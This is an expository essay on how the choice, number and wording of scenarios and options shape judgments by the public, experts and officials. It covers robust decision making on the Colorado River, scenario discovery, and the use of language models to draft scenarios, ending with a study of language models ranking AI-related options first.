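Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the tendency to judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. A cause that isn't listed is harder to think of. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, favour another explanation for at least part of the effect. People first give every branch an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. They start from about 14 per cent per branch when there are seven branches and 25 per cent when there are four.

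The two explanations predict different answers to a question about business schools. Fox and Clemen asked people for the probability that the magazine *Business Week* would next rank a school other than Wharton first. Naming the obvious candidates (Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford) within that question should have brought them to mind, but people's answers rose only when each school had its own branch. If the same holds for scenarios, mentioning storm surges in a brief's paragraph about other risks will correct the council's view much less than giving them their own scenario.

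The way a numerical range is divided also affects the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study or practise probability assessment professionally, how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them gave probabilities for five ranges, of which only the top one was above 1,000. The other half were given five ranges of which four were above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12 per cent in the first group and 27 per cent in the second. Dividing probability evenly among the ranges would have given 20 and 80 per cent, so these experts used what they knew, but the choice of ranges still more than doubled the median.

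The size of the bias depends heavily on how much people know about the subject. Business students estimated the probabilities of different year-end closing ranges for two stock indexes. Some saw "4,000 or below" as a single range, and others saw it divided into three. For the Jakarta index, which the typical student knew nothing about, the median probability of 4,000 or below was 25 per cent with one range and 75 per cent with three, exactly what an even split across all the ranges would give. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25 and 50 per cent. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen conclude from five studies that the bias shrinks with knowledge but that even top experts in decision analysis show it.

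People who plan under deep uncertainty are in roughly the same position as the students were with the Jakarta index. They also often receive scenarios without probabilities, so the obvious starting point is to treat each scenario as equally likely. A reader who did this with the seven CMIP7 scenarios would put the chance of warming below 2 °C in 2100 at 43 per cent, because three of the seven end below that level. The designers didn't intend the number of scenarios to indicate likelihood.

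Dividing the possibilities is part of selection, but wording alone can also suggest a division. This is framing, because it doesn't add anything to a list or remove anything from it. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked students in Chicago either how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, or how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. The median answers were 30 and 15 per cent respectively.

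Ding and Feldman repeated several of these tests with 603 Americans in a preregistered study, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. The medians for the Sunday question were 24 and 15 per cent. Four of the five judgements shifted in the expected direction, though mostly by less than in the original study. The fifth, about which of thirty companies' shares would do best, showed no reliable difference.

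The more important result for policy is that people's choices in the replication didn't shift with their probability estimates. In the original study, 23 per cent of students took a risky bet over a safer one when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11 per cent did when it suggested many. In the replication the figures were 21 and 24 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tests weren't identical, because Ding and Feldman paid everyone the same amount, whereas some of the original students received a reward that depended on their choice. Still, people can presumably revise a probability without changing their decision if the revision is small enough.

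Other studies of choice have had mixed results. An earlier experiment found that people spread their picks of sweets across the bowls in which they were offered. Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear effect like this in three experiments with 300 people, but a later replication of the earlier experiment succeeded. Ding and Feldman also describe research by Feng and colleagues (2020) that is closer to an official's work. When a list grouped job applicants by gender, nationality or university, people chose applicants who varied more on that attribute. Experienced human resources staff did the same.

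### Imagined outcomes and detailed stories

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Some students also had to explain how the imagined victory came about, but this made no further difference, so imagining the outcome seems to have been enough.

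Carroll ran a second experiment with 93 students, who imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. But what they imagined didn't change the results they predicted for the season itself, so imagining an outcome doesn't always make people expect it more.

Imagining an outcome can also change what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) had some American homeowners listen to the advantages of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying them. About 20 per cent of the listeners later subscribed, compared with 47 per cent of those who imagined enjoying them.

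People who read a scenario imagine the future it describes, so an adviser who decides which future to write up also decides which one gets this advantage. Slovic and colleagues suspect that merely discussing an improbable hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Their example is the scientists who raised the remote risks of genetic engineering in the 1970s and soon regretted it, as the public forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Researchers' detailed descriptions of the consequences of RCP8.5 may have helped to make it the expected future in a similar way.

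Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains are "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods they remembered seemed to limit how large a loss they worried about. A brief describing three moderate river floods would not raise that limit.

Newspapers are a natural example of large-scale selection. Combs and Slovic (1979) counted the deaths reported in two American newspapers over a year. The newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost a hundred times as many people. The public's estimates of how many people die from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported. After adjusting for the true frequencies, the correlation rose to 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. The choice of which deaths to cover may have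 distorted people's estimates even if every article was accurate. But the correlations can't show how much of the distortion came from the newspapers, because editors also print what readers already find important.

Adding detail to a scenario can also make it seem more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned professional forecasters at an international congress. One group gave the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another gave the probability of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second scenario includes the first, so it can't be more likely. Both groups gave very low figures, but the second group's average was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In another problem, a deadly flood caused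 by an earthquake in California seemed more likely to participants than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

The invasion presumably helped because it gave the forecasters a reason for the break. Scenario writers routinely supply such reasons. A reader may find the ending of the Finnish scenario "Global interdependence" more believable because of the financial crisis at its start, even though adding the crisis makes the scenario less likely. Including the crisis is also a form of selection, because the writer has picked one of many paths to the same ending.

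Critics, of whom the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best known, have questioned how much the conjunction fallacy reveals about people's reasoning. The standard test describes Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about discrimination, and most people rate "bank teller and active feminist" as likelier than "bank teller". Gigerenzer (1991) argued that the error largely disappears when people are asked about frequencies, such as how many of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers. Other critics thought readers might take "and" in an unintended sense.

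Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in the journal *Meta-Psychology*, tested both objections in a preregistered study with 1,032 participants. The error appeared for Linda even with frequencies, and they found no sign that the ambiguity of "and" explained it. But the error didn't appear for a second character, James, so the effect seems to depend on the story. Paying for correct answers helps a little. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 3,276 participants, found that payment multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.4, and that larger payments worked no better than small ones.

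More detail can also make an outcome seem less likely. Suppose the town's brief lists ten separate ways in which the flood wall could fail and gives each a 1 per cent chance. The total is close to 10 per cent, but a reader may think that failure is very unlikely. Earlier experiments found this pattern, which is called the Unlikelihood Effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed those experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small number of people who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. They tested whether these people had misunderstood the probabilities. A brief can avoid the problem by printing the total.

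### The middle of the set

When people choose among options that trade one advantage against another, such as quality against price, they tend to avoid the extremes. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, showed that a product gains customers when a change in the range makes it the compromise. Simonson and Tversky (1992) found that people divided evenly between a camera at $170 and a better one at $240. When people could also choose a third at $470, 57 per cent chose the $240 camera and the rest divided about evenly between the other two.

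The new camera took customers almost entirely from the cheapest one, although neither of the original cameras had changed. This effect of the middle position matters to an adviser who wants the town to build staged defences, which are already the middle option between building the wall and waiting. They would lose that position if the adviser dropped the wall from the brief, and the ordinary wall would take it if the adviser added a gigantic wall that nobody wants. Changing the list of policies in this way is agenda-setting. The adviser can also move the middle through the selection of scenarios, by adding or removing a future at one end.

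Findings about camera purchases may not apply directly to scenarios. A shopper may choose the middle option because it is easy to justify, whereas a planner who settles on the middle scenario is treating it as a forecast. The history of IS92a suggests that planners also favor the middle option, though the use of RCP8.5 shows that they don't always.

### Gains and losses

The most famous experiment on framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students chose between two programmes to fight an unusual disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme, the sure option. Another group read about the same outcomes in terms of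 deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the sure option.

Both versions describe the same programmes, with the same average number of survivors. The usual explanation is that people prefer certainty when they think about gains and will gamble to avoid a loss. A minister who reads how many homes a flood wall saves could therefore decide differently from one who reads how many would still be lost.

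Later studies have also found the effect, but at a smaller size. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found an effect about half as big as the original. Kühberger (1998) combined 136 papers on gain and loss framing, with nearly 30,000 participants, and found an average effect that was small to moderate and varied a great deal with study design.

Part of the effect in this most famous case of framing may come from omission. The phrase "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so readers have to infer what happens to them. Kühberger (1995) found that the difference between the two versions disappeared when the text stated both numbers. Some readers may also take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions describe different facts to them. As with selection, the remedy is to state what was left out.

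Rewording can change estimates even more than it changes choices. In an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor (1980), reported by Slovic and colleagues, people judged how deadly various conditions were. Asked how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die of it, they gave an average of about 13,000, fairly close to the true figure of 16,250. Others estimated how many people survive a heart attack for each one who dies. Converted to the same scale, their average was 131 deaths per 100,000, about a hundredth of the first estimate. The gap is partly due to few people realising that a death rate of 16 per cent means only about five survivors for every death. An adviser who collects expert estimates for a scenario could get very different numbers depending on how the question is worded.

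### Officials and politicians

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found them at least as prone to the usual errors as other citizens. Whether options were worded as gains or losses strongly affected the politicians' willingness to take risks. They were also more inclined than the citizens to stick with a policy described as the status quo, and to keep putting money into a failing project because they had already spent some on it.

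*Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) found that framing also affects unelected officials. In its experiments, staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, whose job is to give impartial advice based on evidence, chose differently depending on whether options were worded as gains or losses. They also interpreted data in ways that suited their political views. This bias could make selecting scenarios a more effective way to steer decisions, because an official who already favours a policy has little reason to ask what the brief left out.

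Both studies tested wording and habits of decision, not the omission of possibilities. The evidence on how omission affects professionals comes mainly from other trades, such as the mechanics and the decision analysts, though some comes from experiments with planning tools and sets of scenarios. Officials are probably susceptible too, since omissions affected the mechanics even with a machine they repaired every day. The size of the effect in a ministry is much harder to estimate, because officials usually have more time, colleagues and earlier reports to draw on than the people who looked at the fault tree did.

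### Competing frames and discussion

Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, tested how framing works when people hear more than one side, as they usually do in politics. Some participants read a problem in one wording and then in the other. Some discussed it in groups whose members had read different wordings, and others in groups whose members had all read the same one. The effect of the wording shrank greatly, and sometimes vanished, when people met the opposite wording, whether on paper or in conversation. Discussion among people who had read the same wording reduced the effect less. Participants with more relevant expertise were also harder to influence.

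In a further experiment with officials, Banuri and colleagues found some support for this, as discussion appeared to reduce some of the officials' errors. Framing is therefore a weaker tool in a parliament or a busy ministry than in a laboratory. Opponents of a policy have good reason to restate its benefits as losses, and they need only the original text to do so.

The same remedy probably does less against selection. Council members who have all read about the same three floods are like Druckman's groups with a single wording, and rewording those floods won't reveal one that was left out. One of the members has to know about it already. Even the mechanics, who knew about starters and ignition systems, restored less than half of the missing share. A closer equivalent of Druckman's mixed groups would be to give half the council a brief on three other floods and let the two halves argue.

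## Choosing scenarios by where a plan fails, and tests with decision-makers

A council that has read about three river floods could also ask its engineers which floods would get over the proposed wall. The engineers would test the design against all two hundred floods and work out what the ones that get over it have in common. If most of them involve a storm surge, the brief would include a surge, even if the engineers had always thought of flooding as caused by rain.

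Robust decision making, a method from RAND, does this with thousands of futures. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* contrasts such methods with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which experts settle on a prediction and then look for a policy to suit it. That can tempt experts to sound more certain than the evidence allows. In robust decision making, analysts start with a policy and look for the conditions in which it fails. People who disagree about the future may still agree on a policy that does tolerably well in most of the futures they worry about. Costa Rica used the method to evaluate its emissions pledge under the Paris Agreement, but the best-known application is on the Colorado River.

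### 23,508 futures for one river

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the southwestern United States and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 compact allots 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year to four upstream states and the same amount to three downstream states, and a 1944 treaty allots another 1.5 million to Mexico. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) calls the basin's future deeply uncertain for several reasons, including an unexpectedly long and severe drought, widely varying projections of streamflow and demand, and users with conflicting priorities.

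In 2010 the seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began studying whether the river could meet their needs until 2060. RAND tested robust decision making in a pilot, and the agency then adopted it for the study.

The analysts assembled 1,959 sequences of river flow from historical records, reconstructions of the climate before records began, and climate models. They combined each sequence with six scenarios for water demand and two for reservoir operation, which gave 23,508 futures. A model then simulated the existing management of the river in each future, month by month.

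Next, the analysts defined failure. For the downstream states, a run failed if Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, fell below an elevation of 1,000 feet. For the upstream states, it failed if the water they passed downstream averaged less than 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten years.

An algorithm then searched for simple conditions that pick out the failures. For the downstream states, it found the combination of a long-term average river flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and at least one eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. The study called this scenario "Low Historical Supply" because such conditions had already occurred. The analysts also worked out which climates produce them. All the projected climates were at least 2 °F warmer than the past, and in those the downstream states were at risk unless precipitation was at least 5 per cent above its historical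 average.

The flow pattern in the upstream states' scenario, "Declining Supply", occurs only in the projections from climate models. If analysts had built the pool from past records alone, no algorithm could have found it. As with the pandemic missing from the Finnish scenarios, the contents of the pool limit what can be selected.

### Coverage and density

The search for such conditions is called scenario discovery. A common algorithm starts with a box that contains every run. It removes a thin slice from one side, for example the runs with the highest rainfall, choosing whichever slice leaves the largest share of failures among the remaining runs. It repeats this many times, and the analyst decides where to stop. The final box is defined by limits on a few variables, so the analyst can describe it in a sentence, as with the two conditions on the Colorado.

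Analysts judge a box by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that lie inside it, and its density, which is the share of runs inside it that are failures. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a box holding 180 runs contains 150 of the failures. Its coverage is 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent, and its density is 150 out of 180, or 83 per cent.

Raising one of these numbers usually lowers the other. The table compares this box with a narrower and a wider one from the same invented pool.

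| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 95 | 48% | 95% |
| Middle | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Wide | 300 | 190 | 95% | 63% |

The algorithm can produce all three boxes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one is correct. A supporter of the plan might prefer the narrow box because it makes the plan appear to fail only under extreme conditions. An opponent might prefer the wide box because it makes quite ordinary futures look dangerous, even though the plan survives in more than a third of the futures in that box.

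The middle box leaves out 820 runs, 50 of which are failures. The analyst can run the algorithm again on those 820 to look for a second box. If the 50 failures share a cause, they may become a second scenario. If they are scattered, no simple scenario will describe them, and a brief that contains only the boxes will omit them. But the analyst can at least print the coverage next to the scenario so the council knows that a quarter of the failures lie outside it, whereas the mechanics who looked at the pruned fault tree had no such figure.

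Density depends on how the analysts chose to sample the futures, so a density of 83 per cent doesn't mean that the plan has an 83 per cent chance of failing if the scenario's conditions come about. The overall failure rate depends on the sample too. If the analysts added 1,000 very wet futures in which the plan succeeds, the failure rate would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, although nothing about the plan or the climate had changed. The coverage and density of the box would stay the same as long as the new futures fell outside it.

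### What the analysts still have to decide

Anyone with the model runs can repeat scenario discovery, which is not true of choosing scenarios by hand. However, the analysts' earlier decisions largely determine which scenarios result.

One of these is the definition of failure. A run in which Lake Mead drops to 999 feet counts as the same failure as one in which it drops to 900, while a run in which it never drops below 1,001 feet counts as a success. If the analysts had set the threshold at 1,050 feet, more runs would have failed, probably including some with milder droughts, and the scenario would have described a less severe future.

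They also have to decide whose failure to count. The upstream and downstream states got different scenarios from the same pool because they had different objectives, and users within a state can differ too. *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios* assesses the vulnerability of each of the hundreds of users who hold water rights in the part of the upper basin within the state of Colorado. Under the state's water law, older rights generally take priority in a shortage, so a drought that ruins a farmer with a recent right may hardly affect a neighbour with an old one. A scenario based on the average user's failure could misrepresent how vulnerable both farmers are.

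Building the pool involves assumptions even when analysts try to avoid them. Some planners use scenario-neutral sampling, which varies each uncertain factor evenly over a wide range and independently of the others, instead of relying on particular climate projections. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that evenness and independence are also assumptions, and may not match how rivers and their users behave. These assumptions could change which factors seem most important and which policies seem most robust. For instance, if hot years in a basin are usually dry, independent sampling will fill much of the pool with hot, wet years that seldom happen.

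Which plan is tested also matters, since scenarios that expose one plan's failures can make the alternatives look better than they are. In the example with six futures, if a council deciding whether to build the wall or wait saw only the futures in which one plan fails, it would choose the other.

The usual safeguard is to test every plan in every future and compare all the results. The Colorado study did this with four portfolios of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. Portfolio B concentrated on reliable supply and Portfolio C on the environment. Portfolio A contained every measure in B or C, and Portfolio D contained only the measures found in both. In each run, the model added measures whenever the reservoirs or the river fell below set levels.

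In the Declining Supply futures, A and B left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years and cost $5.5 to 7.5 billion a year. C protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 to 5.25 billion. In many plausible futures, none of the four was enough. Bloom extended the analysis in 2015 and estimated that the basin will probably need more drastic measures, such as water markets or new technology, if a severe decline in supply is about 30 per cent likely. Lempert and Nakicenovic had wanted this kind of threshold for climate policy.

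The states have since gone ahead with the measures that looked worthwhile in most futures. It is hard to know how much the scenarios contributed to this, because some of the measures, such as urban conservation, would have had supporters anyway.

### Picking scenarios that differ from one another

A planner can also ignore the plans and pick the futures that differ most from one another. The planner can do this before anyone has proposed a policy, and then use the same scenarios for every proposal. Supporters of a plan also can't complain that somebody chose the scenarios to make it fail.

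Scenarios chosen because a plan fails in them go out of date when the plan changes. If the town adds a surge barrier, the storm surge that used to break its defences may no longer do so, and the engineers have to search again for conditions that break the new design. Repeating the search is useful for improving a plan, but awkward for a ministry that wants all its departments to use one set of scenarios for five years.

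Scenarios picked for diversity may differ in many ways that don't matter to the decision. Two futures may be far apart because one has a much larger population, even though the flood wall performs identically in both. The selection also depends on which variables the planner uses to measure distance, much as the weights for IPCC scenarios did. A planner who measures rainfall in six ways and sea level in one will get scenarios that vary more in rainfall than in sea level.

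Picking for failure alone can instead produce scenarios that are too similar. The five worst futures for a reservoir may be five versions of the same drought, leaving no room for one in which demand doubles. Carlsen and colleagues therefore combine the two rules, and tried the combination on water infrastructure in three African river basins. Someone still has to decide how to balance the two aims, but a critic can change that balance and see which scenarios drop out.

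### Hundreds of nearly equal energy plans

Energy modellers face a similar problem when choosing which plans, rather than which futures, to present. Their models usually calculate the cheapest energy system that meets a target, but very different systems may cost only slightly more. Many modellers now generate hundreds of these near-optimal alternatives, often within 5 to 20 per cent of the lowest cost. A government could choose to build any of them, so leaving some out is a form of agenda-setting.

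Nobody can compare hundreds of energy systems, and a few examples picked by hand could easily leave out the best alternative. In *Streamlining Energy Transition Scenarios to Key Policy Decisions*, Baader, Moret and colleagues (2023) try to take all the systems into account by using a decision tree, a simple machine-learning method that splits a collection into groups, one question at a time.

One of their collections contains 441 designs for a European energy system that uses no fossil fuels and no energy from outside Europe. They describe each design by five quantities: the shares of heating and of transport that run on electricity, the share of the available bioenergy that Europe uses, the average electricity imports of each country, and storage capacity. All five vary widely across the designs. The share of electric heating, for example, ranges from 4 to 100 per cent.

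The tree reduces the 441 designs to three decisions. The most important is how much bioenergy to use, because with little of it, nearly all heating and transport have to run on electricity. With plenty of bioenergy, the next decision is how much storage to build. Designs with a lot of storage can keep each country's imports down, but they need fully electric transport and mostly electric heating. Designs with little storage need medium to high imports, and the third decision is whether to make most heating electric. If most heating is electric, transport can be electric or not. Otherwise, transport has to be almost entirely electric.

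This shows a minister what each choice rules out, which would be hard to see from three or four sample designs. But the tree shows only trade-offs among the quantities included in it. Baader and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing the quantities with the people affected. Land use isn't among the five, so a rural council couldn't tell from the tree which designs would cover the most countryside. The original modellers also required Europe to be self-sufficient in every design, so the tree includes no option to import energy.

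The second collection contains 1,000 global pathways that keep warming in 2100 below 2 °C. They differ in 18 uncertain inputs, and for each combination the model calculates a new energy system. The tree uses only two decisions here, how far to electrify heating and how far to electrify industry, and produces three storylines. Baader and colleagues then used scenario discovery to find which inputs lead to which storyline. They needed only two of the 18 inputs, how strongly the climate responds to emissions and how strongly energy demand grows with factors such as population and income. The storyline with the most fossil fuel tends to occur when both are low.

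They conclude that relying on fossil fuels is a bet on a mild climate response and slow growth in demand, while a system with a lot of renewable energy and electrification is the safe choice. This is convincing for the temperature limit but less clear for cost, because the model received each future's inputs in advance and designed a system to match. In robust decision making, analysts would hold one system fixed and run it through all 1,000 futures. They could then see how much more than necessary a renewable system would cost if the climate responded weakly.

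### How far the choice of scenarios changes the ranking of plans

In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) measured whether sensible selection rules that yield different scenarios also lead to different decisions. They used the Lake Problem, a standard test case. In it, a town earns money from activities that release phosphorus into its lake. Cutting the pollution is expensive, but the lake deteriorates abruptly if phosphorus exceeds some threshold, and nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies.

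A program supplied 4,611 plans, each setting the permitted pollution for every year of a century. The futures vary in five inputs, such as how fast the lake cleans itself. McPhail and colleagues sampled these futures in three ways. The first spread the scenarios evenly over all the possibilities. The second arranged them along a line from the best conditions to the worst. The third grouped them around four distinct futures, as happens when planners take the four RCPs and run several climate models for each. The three methods produced 300 sets in all, each with 20 to 100 scenarios.

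They then scored every plan on every set of scenarios by eleven measures of robustness, including average performance, worst-case performance and largest regret. The scores generally differed by more than 10 per cent between sampling methods. The four clusters differed most from the other two, because they missed whole levels of performance, especially near the lake's threshold. The number of scenarios usually mattered much less than where they lay.

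The ranking of the plans changed far less. For most measures, a plan that beat another under one sampling method also beat it under the others. The main exceptions were three measures based on the spread or shape of a plan's results, and one case in which so many plans had a perfect score that tiny differences changed their order. McPhail and colleagues conclude that planners would reach similar decisions on this problem however they obtained their scenarios, but expect the specific results to apply only to this case.

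This is the best evidence that selection may matter less than the earlier examples suggest, but the statistic they used can miss a change in which plan ranks first. It compares every possible pair of plans, and 4,611 plans make about 10.6 million pairs. If a new set of scenarios pushed the best plan down to hundredth place and changed nothing else, only 99 of those pairs would change order. The statistic would barely move, even though the town would now build something else. The damage might be small, since plans near the top of such a long list are often almost equally good. A council choosing between a wall, staged defences and waiting can't count on its options being that close.

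The scenario sets were also much larger than most decision-makers see, and they came from neutral sampling rules. The test shows that careful analysts who sample differently can expect to rank these plans similarly. It is weak evidence about briefs with only three scenarios, and even weaker evidence about cases where an adviser picks those three to favour a plan.

A change in a plan's score can matter even when the ranking of plans stays the same. Suppose a regulator requires the town to keep its lake below the threshold in 95 per cent of years. A 10 per cent change in a plan's score could then determine whether the plan is legal, even if it is still the best one available.

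In other cases the ranking does change. McPhail and colleagues cite work by Kwakkel and others (2012) on planning an airport, in which a fixed plan did better than one designed to adapt when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but worse when they covered a wide range. This makes sense because flexibility costs money and pays off only if the future can turn out very differently from what the planners expect. Whoever sets the width of the range can therefore determine which plan does better without changing either plan. A study of urban water supply in North Carolina also found that analysts' choices of method, including how they sampled futures and defined robustness, led to substantially different plans.

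The program had also optimised all the plans in the Lake Problem for a single reference scenario, so it may have left out plans that do slightly worse in that scenario but much better in most others. When analysts instead search for plans under several scenarios, chosen for both relevance and diversity, they find more robust plans and a wider variety of trade-offs. The choice of scenarios can therefore influence a decision both when a program designs the options and when someone compares them.

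### Experts, forecasters and negotiators

Decision-makers may not follow a model's rankings, so the effect of scenarios on people needs separate tests. Some of these tests change which futures people think about, and others change only how the same information looks on the page.

*Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) came closest to testing how the choice of scenario affects judgment. Experts assessed long-term investments with the help of scenarios, and their opinion of an investment rose or fell with how well it did in the scenario they had used. An adviser who chose a scenario in which a port does well could therefore expect experts to think better of the port. After working with several scenarios, the experts tended to prefer more flexible investments. That preference may well be wise, but it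 means that presenting several scenarios tends to favor a flexible plan over a fixed one.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested whether scenarios help people forecast demand for a product and decide how much to make. The article's title, *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts and production decisions*, states the result. The experiment varied whether people received scenarios at all, so it concerns the content of a brief more than its format. Showing a good case and a bad case is a common way to make a brief look balanced, but the result is a warning that this kind of balance doesn't guarantee a better decision.

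Scenarios may do less harm and more good in policy under deep uncertainty than in production decisions. A vivid story can distract people at a factory from its record of past sales, but a government planning for 2100 has no such record.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the scenario hypothesis*, compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants used a computer tool to explore many strategies for managing a fishery with several objectives and great uncertainty, and then recommended one. The tool presented the uncertainty to some participants as scenarios and to others as a forecast. Both groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but those given scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a strategy that did well across the whole range of uncertainty, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

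This was mainly a difference of format. The result supports using scenarios if the goal is robustness, but someone who thinks the worst futures are very unlikely could as fairly say that the scenarios made people too cautious. It also suggests that the choice of scenarios could strongly affect decisions, because if readers concentrate on the worst scenario, an adviser who adds or removes it changes the part of the brief that influences them most.

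In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues varied only the format in which they presented climate projections. At the 2015 climate conference in Paris, they asked more than 200 policymakers and negotiators how much they expected the world to warm by 2100. They then showed each participant a summary of climate model projections, in one of three formats similar to those in IPCC reports, and asked again. Participants moved their estimates towards the projections but gave the projections less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They moved their estimates further when the summary showed each model's estimate as well as the overall range.

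That finding is relevant to scenario selection, although the experiment didn't vary which scenarios people saw. People who can see the individual results behind a summary may trust it more, perhaps because they can judge for themselves whether the models agree. The negotiators' stubbornness also limits what an adviser can achieve, since people with firm beliefs about a subject will discount a brief that contradicts them. The students with the Jakarta stock index, who had no prior beliefs about it, were much easier to persuade.

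Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with business students in Europe. The students began with similar expectations but ended up closer to the models' forecasts, and the format made no difference. Testing the three formats only on students would have suggested that the IPCC could use any of them.

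## What language models include when they write scenarios and options

The engineers in the river town could also ask a language model which floods to describe. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It would describe three believable floods in under a minute, but it would not have picked them from a list of two hundred, so a sceptical councillor could not ask to see the other hundred and ninety-seven. The council's preparations would then depend on which floods such models tend to describe.

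### Who uses them, and for which steps

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides policy work into collecting, interpreting and synthesising material, and drafting. It describes language models as perhaps best at drafting. Public bodies already use models for several of these steps.

Two employees of the public-innovation unit at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, used a language model to write scenarios for internal strategy meetings because they had minutes for work that normally takes weeks. The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* lists their seven prompts. They first described their organisation, its partners and the outside factors that mattered, then asked for the main objectives and for changes that could disrupt them. In the fifth prompt, they told the model to combine these into four contrasting stories with catchy names, and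 in the last two they asked for strategic questions and a summary table. The employees warn that the results aren't fit for official publications without thorough review. The model goes straight from lists of possible changes to four finished stories, so the user never sees which other combinations it might have made.

*Human Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, describes a larger trial run by an Australian state government. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from the Queensland University of Technology, reports that the models cut staff hours by 60 to 70 per cent and costs by about 60 per cent, and that the team produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four. Software also merged items with the same meaning, which removed 95 per cent of the manual work of extracting material. This merging is also a selection step, because if the software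 treats two different warnings as the same, it will drop one of them.

In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues worked with ten managers at the municipal energy and environment company in Borås, Sweden. They gave the managers a grid of seven themes, such as energy prices and who is responsible for waste, with two or three possible developments for each. Two groups each chose one of the 288 possible combinations themselves, and ChatGPT turned these into stories while the managers listened to a presentation.

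The British defence laboratory Dstl uses models earlier in the process, to decide what its analysts read. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future* says analysts used to go through up to 800 articles a month, about 1 per cent of which proved useful. Now a program sorts millions of papers into topics and filters them by date and by more than 200 key phrases, and language models assess documents against a list of criteria. Analysts may never see a development that the key phrases miss.

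Practitioners disagree about how far to trust the scenarios and options that language models write. In the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), many worried about invented facts, bias and the models' reliance on existing knowledge.

### AI at the top of the list

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked eleven models for ranked lists of five recommendations about investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the 20 questions, each asked in five wordings, mentioned AI.

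An AI-related option appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, and its average position when it appeared was 1.23. Since it was second or lower whenever it wasn't first, it must have come first in at least 77 per cent of the lists that included it, which is more than half of all the lists. AI-related options appeared in nearly every list about studies or start-ups, but in only 41 per cent of those about investments.

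This alone doesn't prove a bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, since they all asked for the top, best or most promising options at present. Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

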